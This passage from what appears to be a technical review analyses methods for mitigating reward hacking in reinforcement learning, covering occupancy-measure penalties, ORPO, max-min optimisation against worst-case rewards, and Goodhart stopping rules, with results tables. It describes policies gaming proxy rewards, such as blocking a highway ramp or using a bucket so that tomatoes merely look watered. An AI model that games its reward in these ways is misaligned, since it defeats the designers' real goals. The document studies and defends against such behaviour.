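| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

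Occupancy penalties have their clearest advantage in the insulin task. Without a penalty, the patient's health risk is about eight times as high as under the reference policy. A heavy enough action-level penalty prevents most of this harm, but none of the 21 weights tested improved on the reference policy. The best occupancy penalty brings the score close to that of a policy trained on the true reward. The difference in score between the best occupancy penalty and the best action-level penalty is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.6 for the former and 9.2 for the latter. This fits the earlier account, in which small dose changes accumulate.

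In the traffic simulator, the best occupancy penalty does modestly better than the best action-level penalty, scoring −1.15 (standard deviation 0.06) compared with −1.29 (standard deviation 0.12). A car that stops on a ramp has to keep doing something human drivers seldom do, so a penalty on actions can detect this hack. Once a penalty rules it out, higher speeds and shorter commutes mostly go together, and all six penalties improve on the reference policy.

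In the pandemic task, penalties on actions leave the policy about as good as the reference policy it started from. Penalties on states work best, but the resulting policy still scores far below one trained on the true reward.

Penalties on states alone rank first in the pandemic task and last in traffic. Theorem 5.1 may explain why, since it holds for state occupancy only if the proxy and true rewards both depend on the state alone. In traffic, both rewards include acceleration, which the policy chooses. Penalties on states also do worse than penalties on state-action pairs in the insulin task, where the proxy is the cost of the dose. The pandemic rewards depend mostly on the state of the epidemic and the restrictions in force. A penalty on states lets a policy change restrictions at unusual moments, as long as the resulting epidemic looks familiar.

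On state-action pairs, chi-squared has a higher median than KL in all four tasks, but the difference is large only in the gridworld. On states alone, KL does better in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The comparison slightly favours KL because it was tried with 14 weights and chi-squared with seven, and the best of 14 tends to look better than the best of seven even when the methods are equally good.

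### A penalised policy that beats training on the true reward

In the gridworld, the best penalised policy scores 9.17 on the true reward, while the policy trained directly on that reward scores only 8.54, so the direct training did not find the best possible policy.

The reference policy probably helped, because Laidlaw and colleagues built it by training a policy on the true reward and then adding random moves. The penalised policy therefore had indirect access to the results of that training. Removing the random moves would recover much of the true reward lost to them, and an occupancy penalty allows this because the robot stays among the tomatoes. The discriminator also gives feedback at every step about which squares the reference policy visits, which could help a policy trained from scratch.

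The training settings may have contributed too. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned them mainly so that training without a penalty would optimise the proxy well and produce reward hacking, and did not tune them for training on the true reward. Training on the true reward for longer, or starting from the reference policy, would help separate these explanations. Until then, 8.54 is a poor estimate of the best achievable score.

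The gridworld results also overstate how much action-level penalties help. At the largest penalty weights, the policy can do little except copy the reference policy, yet it scores 6.13, compared with the reference policy's reported 5.86. Most of the apparent improvement from 5.86 to 6.33 may therefore come from differences in evaluation.

### Occupancy as a sign of hacking

In the 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether a larger divergence from the reference policy indicates reward hacking. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as hacking if it had higher proxy reward but lower true reward than the reference policy. They calculated how often a randomly chosen hacking segment had a larger KL divergence than a randomly chosen segment without hacking. This score would be 0.5 for a measure no better than chance and 1 for a perfect measure.

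| Task | KL between occupancy measures | KL between action choices |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gridworld | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The two measures are closest in traffic, where action-level penalties also come closest to matching occupancy penalties. This supports the explanation that occupancy penalties work better because they track hacking more closely. But the scores are probably higher than a monitor would achieve in practice, because many of these runs had a penalty that reduced both divergence and hacking, which made the two correlate.

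### How wide the range of workable weights was

A penalty that works at only one weight does little to help a designer who cannot see the true reward. The next table shows how many of the seven chi-squared weights gave a higher median true reward than the reference policy's.

| Task | Actions | States | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pandemic | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Insulin | 0 | 2 | 3 |
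| Gridworld | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the insulin task, the workable weights for state-action pairs were 0.1 to 0.5 times the proxy's standard deviation, a fivefold range. With KL penalties on occupancy, workable weights spanned roughly a hundredfold range in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but at most a fivefold range in the insulin task.

An occupancy penalty that is too light can be worse than none. In the gridworld, the two lightest chi-squared penalties on state-action pairs gave scores of 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 2.35 for no penalty. In the pandemic task, one light KL penalty on states gave −58, about twice as bad as the −29.6 without a penalty. Theorem 5.1 does not rule this out, because its guarantee does not cover weights below the one it specifies.

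Raising the penalty weight is not always the cautious choice. In the insulin task, a chi-squared weight equal to the proxy's standard deviation gave −113, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, too heavy a penalty would only keep the policy at the reference, and at this weight no policy can score higher than the reference policy on the exact penalised objective. The loss must therefore come from errors in training or in the estimated penalty. One likely cause is that a heavy weight magnifies the discriminator's errors until they outweigh the proxy reward.

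The medians also hide failed runs. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs at 0.1 times the proxy's standard deviation gave a median of −1.35, which looks excellent. But the standard deviation across the five runs was 30.3. Three runs near −1.3 and two near −57, the score without a penalty, would produce almost exactly that spread. A KL penalty on states had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 25.3 at one weight, which suggests that one run in five hacked. (The table of results uses the next weight up, where the median was −1.47 and the spread was small.)

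Five runs are too few to measure such failure rates. Even if all five avoid hacking, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. This matters more for a safety method than for one meant only to raise average performance, because a designer who can't measure the true reward may not notice that the policy they deploy came from a failed run.

### Setting the weight without the true reward

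*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also criticizes Laidlaw and colleagues for using the true reward to select the best penalty weight. This selection helps action-level and occupancy penalties equally, so it does not by itself explain the difference between them, but it makes both look better than they would in practice.

The 2024 preprint proposed a rule for choosing the penalty weight without using the true reward. A designer trains policies at a series of increasing weights, measures how far each diverges from the reference policy, and picks the weight at which the divergence falls most sharply. The table shows the results for KL penalties, with traffic and insulin again in thousands.

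| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions, weight set by the rule | −55.10 | −23.10 | −459.9 | 4.59 |
| KL on states, weight set by the rule | −1.34 | −10.60 | −158.7 | 6.89 |
| KL on state-action pairs, weight set by the rule | −1.25 | −11.88 | −181.7 | 6.84 |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the occupancy results as close to those at the best weight. This is fair for three tasks but wrong for insulin, where the rule leaves the patient's health risk more than twice as high as under the reference policy. With an action-level penalty, the rule fails in all four tasks.

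The chi-squared results suggest a simpler rule, which is to set the penalty's weight to 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, measured by running the reference policy. The best-performing chi-squared penalty on occupancy had this weight in every task. With it, the penalty on state-action pairs gives scores of −1.15 in traffic, −12.18 in the pandemic task, −47.5 for insulin and 9.17 in the gridworld. All four are above the reference policy's scores, though the pandemic improvement is negligible. The rule still needs to be tested on new tasks, because it was derived from these same runs and 0.2 was one of only seven values tried.

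Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the KL penalties with stopping unpenalised training early, at the point where the true reward was highest. Finding that point requires access to the true reward. Early stopping scored −9.18 in the pandemic task, better than any penalty, but its results there varied widely between runs. It barely improved on the reference policy in traffic and did slightly worse than the reference policy in the insulin task.

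### Sensitivity to the algorithm and the reference policy

Some details of the algorithm matter little. Laidlaw and colleagues took the best chi-squared occupancy penalty for each task and made the clipping range ten times wider or narrower, which barely changed the median true reward. In the insulin task, for example, it went from −47.5 to −47.9 and −47.7. Training the policy before the discriminator in each cycle made results slightly worse in every task. The pandemic score fell the most, from −10.68 to −11.51, and its spread across runs more than doubled.

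The choice of reference policy probably matters much more, but the main experiments use only one per task. Laidlaw and colleagues built each one for the study from competent controllers, real government strategies or the true reward. Occupancy penalties also did better in their 2023 tests, but those covered only two environments.

When no good reference policy exists, a designer could reward a policy for moving away from a known hack. The 2024 preprint tested this by training one policy to hack, then giving a second policy a bonus for its occupancy divergence from the first. When divergence was measured over state-action pairs, the second policy scored −1.07 in traffic, better than with any penalty that keeps a policy close to the reference. It scored −14.2 in the pandemic task, −93 for insulin and 5.6 in the gridworld. These three scores were worse than those of the reference policies but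 much better than those from training on the proxy alone.

The same test with action choices instead of occupancy produced no improvement in traffic or the gridworld. In the pandemic task it scored −8.35, which was better than occupancy. The preprint also lists −10.4 for insulin, which is probably an error, because it would be four times better than training on the true reward. A bonus for avoiding one hack does not protect against a different one.

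*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reuses all four simulators, but its gridworld reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. Its method corrects the proxy reward using comparisons between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. The baseline trains policies on the uncorrected proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The corrected reward gives better policies, and the paper attributes the baseline's weaker results to reference policies that are not good enough for any of the divergence penalties it considers.

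That comparison gives the repair method extra information, because the simulated judges who compare behaviour use the true reward. Even so, the repair method matched or outperformed every baseline with a randomly initialised reference policy. An occupancy penalty could not work in that case, because it would keep the trained policy close to random behaviour.

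## Training against the worst reward that fits the proxy

Many possible true rewards have the same correlation $r$ with a given proxy. ORPO trains on the proxy and adds a penalty that covers all of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ICLR 2026) work out which of these rewards would be worst for a given policy and train the policy to do as well as possible under it.

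This has the form of a game. The designer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the true reward that gives this policy the lowest return. The designer wants

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi,R),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains every reward that has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. Fixing the mean and standard deviation loses nothing, because other values would shift and rescale every policy's worst-case return without changing their order. The reference policy's return is then 0, and any other policy's return is its gain in standard deviations.

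### Finding the worst reward

The return is an average over the learned policy's occupancy measure, but the constraints on $R$ are averages over the reference policy's. A change of measure turns the return into an average over the reference policy's occupancy measure too, giving $J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L\,R]$, where $L(s,a)$ is the density ratio of the learned policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's.

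Liu and colleagues then use Lagrange multipliers, which replace each constraint with a price for breaking it. With prices $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ for the correlation, the mean and the variance, setting the derivative with respect to $R(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$R^*(s,a)=\frac{L(s,a)-\lambda_1\tilde Z(s,a)-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_3},$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the standardised proxy. The three constraints determine the prices. Let $g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]$ be the policy's standardised proxy gain, and write $\chi^2$ for $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting the prices gives

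$$R^*=r\tilde Z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-g\tilde Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}.$$

The correlation forces the first term on the adversary. The second term lowers the reward wherever the policy spends more extra time than the proxy reward there would explain. Averaging $R^*$ over the policy's behaviour gives its worst-case gain,

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Setting derivatives to zero finds the true worst-case reward here, even though the method does not always find a minimum and the variance constraint makes the set of allowed rewards non-convex. Once the mean and correlation are fixed, the rest of the reward lies on a sphere. The return is linear in the reward, and a linear function on a sphere has only one minimum and one maximum.

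### How the objective differs from ORPO's

Dividing the worst-case gain by $r$ gives an objective that is easy to compare with ORPO's on the standardised proxy:

$$\text{max-min: } g-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},\qquad\text{ORPO: } g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The max-min weight is larger by a factor of $1/r$, which matters most for poor proxies.

| Correlation $r$ | ORPO weight | Max-min weight |
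|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |

The max-min objective also subtracts the squared proxy gain inside the root. A policy needs a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of at least $g$ to gain $g$ on the proxy. The subtraction removes this unavoidable distance from ORPO's penalty, leaving only the movement that doesn't change the proxy reward.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, with $\cos\theta = r$. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the policy's change in behaviour and the proxy, with $\cos\phi$ equal to the policy's efficiency, $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the worst case the two angles add, and the gain is $\sqrt{\chi^2}\cos(\theta+\phi)$.

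The guaranteed gain is positive when $\theta+\phi$ is below 90°, the same condition as for Theorem 5.1. The new bound is higher than the theorem's, and it is the highest possible bound based on $r$ alone, because the gain under some reward equals it.

The three-state traffic example, with $r=0.78$, shows the size of the difference. The gains below are in the original units of reward.

| Policy | Proxy gain | Bound from Theorem 5.1 | Max-min bound | True gain |
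|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves congestion | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| Blocks the ramp | 0.30 | −0.221 | −0.200 | −0.20 |

For the policy that blocks the ramp, the true reward happens to be the worst possible one, so the max-min bound is exact. For the policy that relieves congestion, the worst reward rates a blocked ramp 5.7 standard deviations above average, free-flowing traffic 0.5 above and congestion 0.7 below. This reward fits the correlation only because the reference policy blocks the ramp 2% of the time. No traffic designer would choose this reward, but it still lowers the bound.

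The adversary can assign more extreme rewards to states that the reference policy visits less often. If the reference policy visits a state once in 100 million steps, the adversary can give that state a reward of nearly −10,000 standard deviations without violating the variance constraint. Like Theorem 5.1, the formula applies only within the reference policy's support.

### Rewards built from known features

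To rule out such implausible rewards, Liu and colleagues developed a second version, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. The adversary can choose only the weights, so the worst reward is a short list of numbers that a designer can read. A large weight suggests that the policy is vulnerable on that feature.

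The algorithm first "whitens" the features, replacing them with mixtures that are uncorrelated under the reference policy, so that it can solve for each weight separately. Whitening requires a reference policy whose behaviour varies enough to exercise every feature. It also weakens the rule against negative weights, because the algorithm applies that rule to the mixtures, and a positive weight on a mixture can imply a negative weight on an original feature.

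In the pandemic task, when the evaluation used all four features of the true reward, the worst reward for the ORPO policy put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, the feature the proxy omits. The proxy's flaw was therefore visible in the weights, but a designer would see it only if they had thought to list political cost as a feature.

The traffic weights are harder to use because a designer would draw opposite conclusions from the training weights and the evaluation weights. During training with the linear version, acceleration had the largest weight in the worst reward, and the gaps between cars had almost none. In the evaluation of the finished policy, the gaps had a weight of 0.76 and acceleration only 0.07.

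The linear version also does worse when its features are wrong. The next table compares worst-case returns over rewards built from the proxy's features, which the algorithm had access to, with worst-case returns over rewards built from the true reward's features.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
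| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the right features, the linear version is the only one whose worst-case score beats the reference policy's score of 0. With the wrong features, its worst-case score drops below 0 in both tasks. It then scores lower than the general version in the traffic task but still much higher in the pandemic task.

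### Tests against ORPO

Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used four simulators and a language-model task whose proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters. The simulators and the task are the same in both papers. Liu and colleagues report five seeds per task but list only seed 0 in their simulator settings, so it is unclear whether the small spreads in their results measure variation between training runs.

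They tried values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both the gridworld and the language model. They tested the linear version only where the rewards have several explicit features. In the tables below, the reference policy scores 0, and the scale differs between tasks.

| True return | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
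|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.91 | −1.04 | 6.0 | 8.30 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | 10.26 | 1.18 | 6.3 | – |
| Max-min | 12.70 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 5.38 |
| Linear max-min | 16.46 | 3.65 | – | – |

| Worst-case return | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | – |
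| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 |
| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | – | – |

The max-min policies have by far the best worst-case returns. This is weak evidence that they are better policies, because their training maximised worst-case return. The enormous losses in the traffic and pandemic tasks also come from reward functions that no designer would intend.

ORPO achieves a higher true return than the general max-min method in the traffic and language-model tasks. Its return is slightly lower in the insulin task and clearly lower in the pandemic task, where it falls below the reference policy and so counts as reward hacking. The linear version nearly matches ORPO in traffic and has the best pandemic score. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose its recommended settings.

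The general max-min policies have worst-case returns below 0 in all four columns. A policy that maximised the max-min objective could not score below 0, because the reference policy scores 0. Either training stopped short of the maximum or errors in the density ratios distorted the scores, since noisy ratios make chi-squared look positive even for two identical policies. The bound therefore does not guarantee that these policies do at least as well as the reference policy, although all four beat it on true reward.

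In another test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights on the true reward's features for each of several values of $r$, keeping only those with the required correlation. Averaged over these rewards, the reference policy did worst at every $r$ in both the traffic and pandemic tasks. The general max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of $r$, but the linear version did best around 0.3 in the traffic task and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic task. The methods differed less at low correlations. This test is better evidence of robustness than scoring policies on the quantity they were trained to maximise, though it covers only two tasks and only rewards built from the listed features.

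For the language model, they also tried an ensemble, training five copies of the small reward model with different seeds and averaging their scores. The resulting policy barely improved on the reference policy's true return, and its worst-case return was lower than the max-min policy's. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the copies but not errors that all five share. A designer could combine the two approaches by using the averaged reward as the proxy in max-min training.

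### How much of ORPO's weakness was estimation

The ORPO variant with a longer-trained discriminator distinguishes between two possible explanations for the results. It keeps ORPO's objective and settings but trains the discriminator for as many updates as the max-min method does.

In the original ORPO code, the traffic discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A classifier that gives every sample even odds has a loss of $2\log 2$, or 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. A loss of 1.39 is also the best achievable when two policies behave identically, but longer training brought the loss below 0.2, which suggests the policies did differ.

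The ORPO traffic policy spent 0.038% of its time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this to 0.018%, and either max-min method reduced it to zero. Worst-case returns improved in every simulator. Part of ORPO's weakness therefore came from poor estimates of the density ratio rather than from its objective.

With better estimates, true return rose in the pandemic task, from below the reference policy's to above it, and rose slightly in the insulin task. But it fell from 16.91 to 10.26 in traffic and from 6.28 to 4.00 in the gridworld. One likely reason is that Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the penalty weights with the weaker discriminator. If that discriminator underestimated the distance from the reference policy, the same weight produces a heavier penalty once the estimate improves.

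Comparing this variant with the max-min method isolates the effect of the new objective. True return is higher in traffic (12.70 compared with 10.26) but almost the same in the pandemic and insulin tasks, so the new objective made less difference to true reward than the headline comparison with ORPO suggests.

Training the discriminator for longer also has drawbacks. In the traffic task, it makes 200 passes over each batch of data, so its low loss may partly come from memorising samples. In the three continuous simulators, Liu and colleagues also count a state as unseen when the discriminator's output is infinite, so an inaccurate discriminator can miss unseen states. They found none in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but acknowledge that they may have failed to detect them. The extra updates lengthened insulin training from about 7 hours to 37, and traffic training from 5 hours to 10.

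They also prove that the average error in the estimated density ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a floor that depends on the discriminator. Halving the error above that floor therefore takes 16 times as many samples. The proof assumes that all density ratios lie between two positive constants, so it does not cover the unseen states that worry designers most.

### Choosing the correlation

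Liu and colleagues say that no principled method yet exists for choosing $r$. They choose the $r$ that gives the best worst-case return, which doesn't require access to the true reward. But the worst-case return of a fixed policy rises with $r$, because a higher correlation leaves the adversary less freedom. Comparing training runs by worst-case return is therefore fair only if they are all evaluated with the same $r$.

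It is safer to underestimate the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward than to overestimate it. If the actual correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the bound still holds for any policy that raises the proxy, but training is more cautious than necessary. If it is lower, the true reward may be worse than any reward the policy trained against. However, assuming a very low $r$ can keep the policy so close to the reference policy that it misses most of the possible improvement.

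### The geometry of achievable behaviour

Angles between rewards also explain why true reward often rises at first and then falls as training pushes the proxy higher. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. In a finite environment, the achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, each reward is a direction, and training on it moves the policy's point as far in that direction as the polytope allows.

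The disagreement between two rewards is measured by the angle between their directions, after removing any part of a reward that no policy can influence. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For example, suppose an assistant receives equal numbers of medical questions and small-talk questions, and can answer each with or without citing sources. The proxy gives 1 for citing sources on a medical question and 0.5 for citing them in small talk. The true reward also gives 1 on a medical question, but gives −0.5 in small talk, where sources are a nuisance. Answers without sources get 0 under both rewards. The angle between the two rewards is 53°.

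| Stage of training | Medical answers with sources | Small-talk answers with sources | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| First boundary | 100% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction, so it cites more sources in both medical answers and small talk. True return rises because the gains in medical answers outweigh the losses in small talk. Once every medical answer has sources, the policy has reached a face of the polytope, and the only way to raise the proxy further is to cite more sources in small talk, which lowers true return.

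The same thing can happen in larger environments whenever training reaches a new face and changes direction. As long as the angle is below 90°, a small step from a policy inside the polytope raises true return, but a step along a face may not. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for steepest ascent, an idealised algorithm that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and they expect ordinary training to follow a roughly similar path. They also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance falls as steepest ascent continues, so the later stages of training are riskier.

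In the example, true return ends below its peak but above its starting value. The example is therefore a case of Goodhart's law, but if the starting policy is the reference, it is not reward hacking as defined earlier.

### Stopping before true reward falls

Suppose a designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step is safe for every true reward within that angle if the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least $\sin\theta$ times what it would be without boundaries. Their rule stops training at the first step that fails this test. In the example, the gain per unit of distance drops to 45% of its initial value at the first boundary. The threshold for 53° is 80%, so training stops there, at the peak of true return. Training would continue only if the designer could show that the angle was below 27°, because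 no true reward that close to the proxy would penalise sources in small talk.

This test is almost the same as the one in Theorem 5.1, which guarantees a gain when efficiency exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the two thresholds are equal if $r=\cos\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case return, instead of stopping along one training path. Its penalty is proportional to $\tan\theta$ times the policy's distance from the proxy's direction, and the max-min weight, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, is also $\tan\theta$.

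The methods measure distance differently. Karwowski and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, which needs no reference policy, whereas chi-squared penalizes a move into a state more heavily the less often the reference policy visits that state. Karwowski and colleagues' angle has an advantage when a proxy's errors are harmless. In the earlier example of a program that receives two types of request, the correlation is only 0.5 but the angle is zero, so their rule would let training continue to the best policy.

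But the angle also gives rare states full weight. In the three-state traffic example, if policies could reach any mixture of the three states, the angle would be 109° even though the correlation is 0.78. No optimisation of the proxy could then be certified as safe. To bound the angle, a designer must know how accurate the proxy is in every situation policies could reach, including those no trusted policy has visited. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the data behind a learned reward or from expert judgements. If the bound is too small, their rule may not prevent any reward hacking.

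They tested the rule in gridworlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, with up to 512 states in the random ones. For each environment, they drew two random rewards and blended them to make proxies at different angles from the true reward, which gave 30,400 data points. True return fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The fall was less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

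With the stopping rule, true return never fell. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. In the four-fifths of cases where true return would not have fallen without the rule, stopping early could not help.

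## What the constraint costs in task performance

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. Occupancy penalties similarly lose true reward, because good behaviour can take a policy away from the reference policy and the penalty discourages that movement too.

### How much of the available improvement the penalties captured

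The simulator results of Laidlaw and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the performance lost to the constraint. For each task, we can measure how much a penalised policy closes the gap in true reward between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the insulin task, the reference policy scores −72.6 thousand and the policy trained on the true reward scores −43.4 thousand. The best policy trained with an occupancy penalty scores −47.5 thousand, which closes 86% of the gap.

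| Task | Share closed by the best occupancy penalty | Share closed by the KL penalty on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 84% | 70% |
| Insulin | 86% | −3% |
| Pandemic | 21% | 1% |
| Gridworld | 124% | 18% |

A negative share means that the policy did worse than the reference policy.

These figures are best cases because the penalty weights in both columns were chosen using the true reward. The kind of penalty in the occupancy column was chosen the same way, with chi-squared on state-action pairs used in three tasks and KL on states in the pandemic task. A designer who used chi-squared on state-action pairs everywhere, at 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, would have closed the same share of the gap in three tasks but only 1% in the pandemic task. The gridworld figure exceeds 100% because training on the true reward did not find the best policy. If the same happened in the other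 tasks, their real gaps are wider and the shares closed are smaller.

The penalty does not account for all of the remaining gap. In the pandemic task, the proxy gives a policy little incentive to end a lockdown. Even unpenalised training on the proxy, stopped at the best moment, closed only about 32% of the gap. The penalty therefore seems to account for at least the difference between 21% and 32%. Much of the rest may be improvement that training on this proxy could not have produced.

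### When any penalty weight can work

A heavier penalty suppresses hacking and improvement together, so a designer needs a weight that is heavy enough for one and light enough for the other. Such a weight does not always exist. Consider three policies: the reference policy, a good policy and a hacking policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{hack}}$ be the gains in proxy return over the reference policy, and let $D_{\text{good}}$ and $D_{\text{hack}}$ be the distances from it, measured by KL or by the square root of chi-squared. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the good policy ranks first only if

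$$\Delta_{\text{good}}-\lambda D_{\text{good}}>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{good}}-\lambda D_{\text{good}}>\Delta_{\text{hack}}-\lambda D_{\text{hack}}.$$

The left inequality puts the good policy above the reference policy and gives an upper limit on the weight, $\lambda<\Delta_{\text{good}}/D_{\text{good}}$. The right inequality puts it above the hacking policy, and rearranges to

$$\lambda\,(D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{good}})>\Delta_{\text{hack}}-\Delta_{\text{good}}.$$

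Suppose that the hack earns more proxy reward than the good policy, which is what makes it tempting. If the hack is also farther from the reference policy, both brackets are positive, and dividing gives a lower limit on the weight:

$$\lambda>\frac{\Delta_{\text{hack}}-\Delta_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{good}}}.$$

If the hack is nearer or equally far, no positive weight satisfies the inequality, because the hack already has the higher proxy return and would be penalised no more heavily.

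The lower limit is below the upper limit exactly when

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{good}}}>\frac{\Delta_{\text{hack}}}{D_{\text{hack}}}.$$

So a workable weight exists only if the good policy earns more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does. With the square root of chi-squared as the distance, this ratio is the efficiency from the discussion of Theorem 5.1, apart from a constant factor. Even a distant hack can rule out a workable weight if its proxy reward is high enough.

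The three-state traffic example shows both outcomes. The $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.20 for relieving congestion and 1.44 for blocking the ramp. The table varies only the proxy reward for a blocked ramp.

| Proxy reward for a blocked ramp | Proxy gain from relieving congestion | Proxy gain from blocking the ramp | Weight must be above | Weight must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
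| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In the top row, any weight between 0.16 and 0.49 works, including the 0.32 given by Theorem 5.1. No weight works in the bottom row, because blocking the ramp ranks first at weights below 0.69 and the reference policy ranks first at higher ones. The proxy in the bottom row still correlates positively with the true reward (0.26), so it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy.

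### A feasibility test in four gridworlds

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested how often a workable weight exists, using four gridworlds that each have a "safe" variant with no opportunity to hack.

- In Box Moving, an agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays a spurious bonus of 5.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a cell that costs reward only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always penalises crossing it.
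- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, delivered diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks lose 1, until the agent flips a switch that makes each rock appear to earn 10.

For each of ten random seeds, Opryshko and colleagues trained a reference policy in the safe variant, a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and normally takes the best one. They made the policies stochastic in two ways. The $\epsilon$-greedy version takes the best action but moves at random 5% of the time, and the softmax version gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value. They then estimated returns and occupancy measures from 1,000 runs of each policy and checked whether any weight satisfied both inequalities.

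| Gridworld | Softmax policies, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Softmax policies, KL | $\epsilon$-greedy policies, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | $\epsilon$-greedy policies, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of seeds. Across all combinations, a workable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases. Even where most seeds had one, the same weight might not have worked for all of them.

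The size of the hack's proxy reward probably explains much of the pattern. Crossing the unsupervised cell saves only a few steps, so a light penalty can outweigh the gain. A rock that appears to give ten times the reward of a diamond is much harder to deter. If the hack's proxy gain is ten times that of the good policy, the penalty deters it only if the hack is also more than ten times as far from the reference policy. This is especially unlikely with KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio.

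The results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the policies stochastic, which has little to do with reward hacking. Switching from softmax to $\epsilon$-greedy raises the share in Box Moving from 0% to 60% or 40%, and lowers it in Absent Supervisor from 100% to 40% or 50%. A softmax policy chooses almost at random when the action values are close, as they are when a wrong step causes only a short delay. The softmax version of the good policy may therefore be much worse than the policy the researchers trained.

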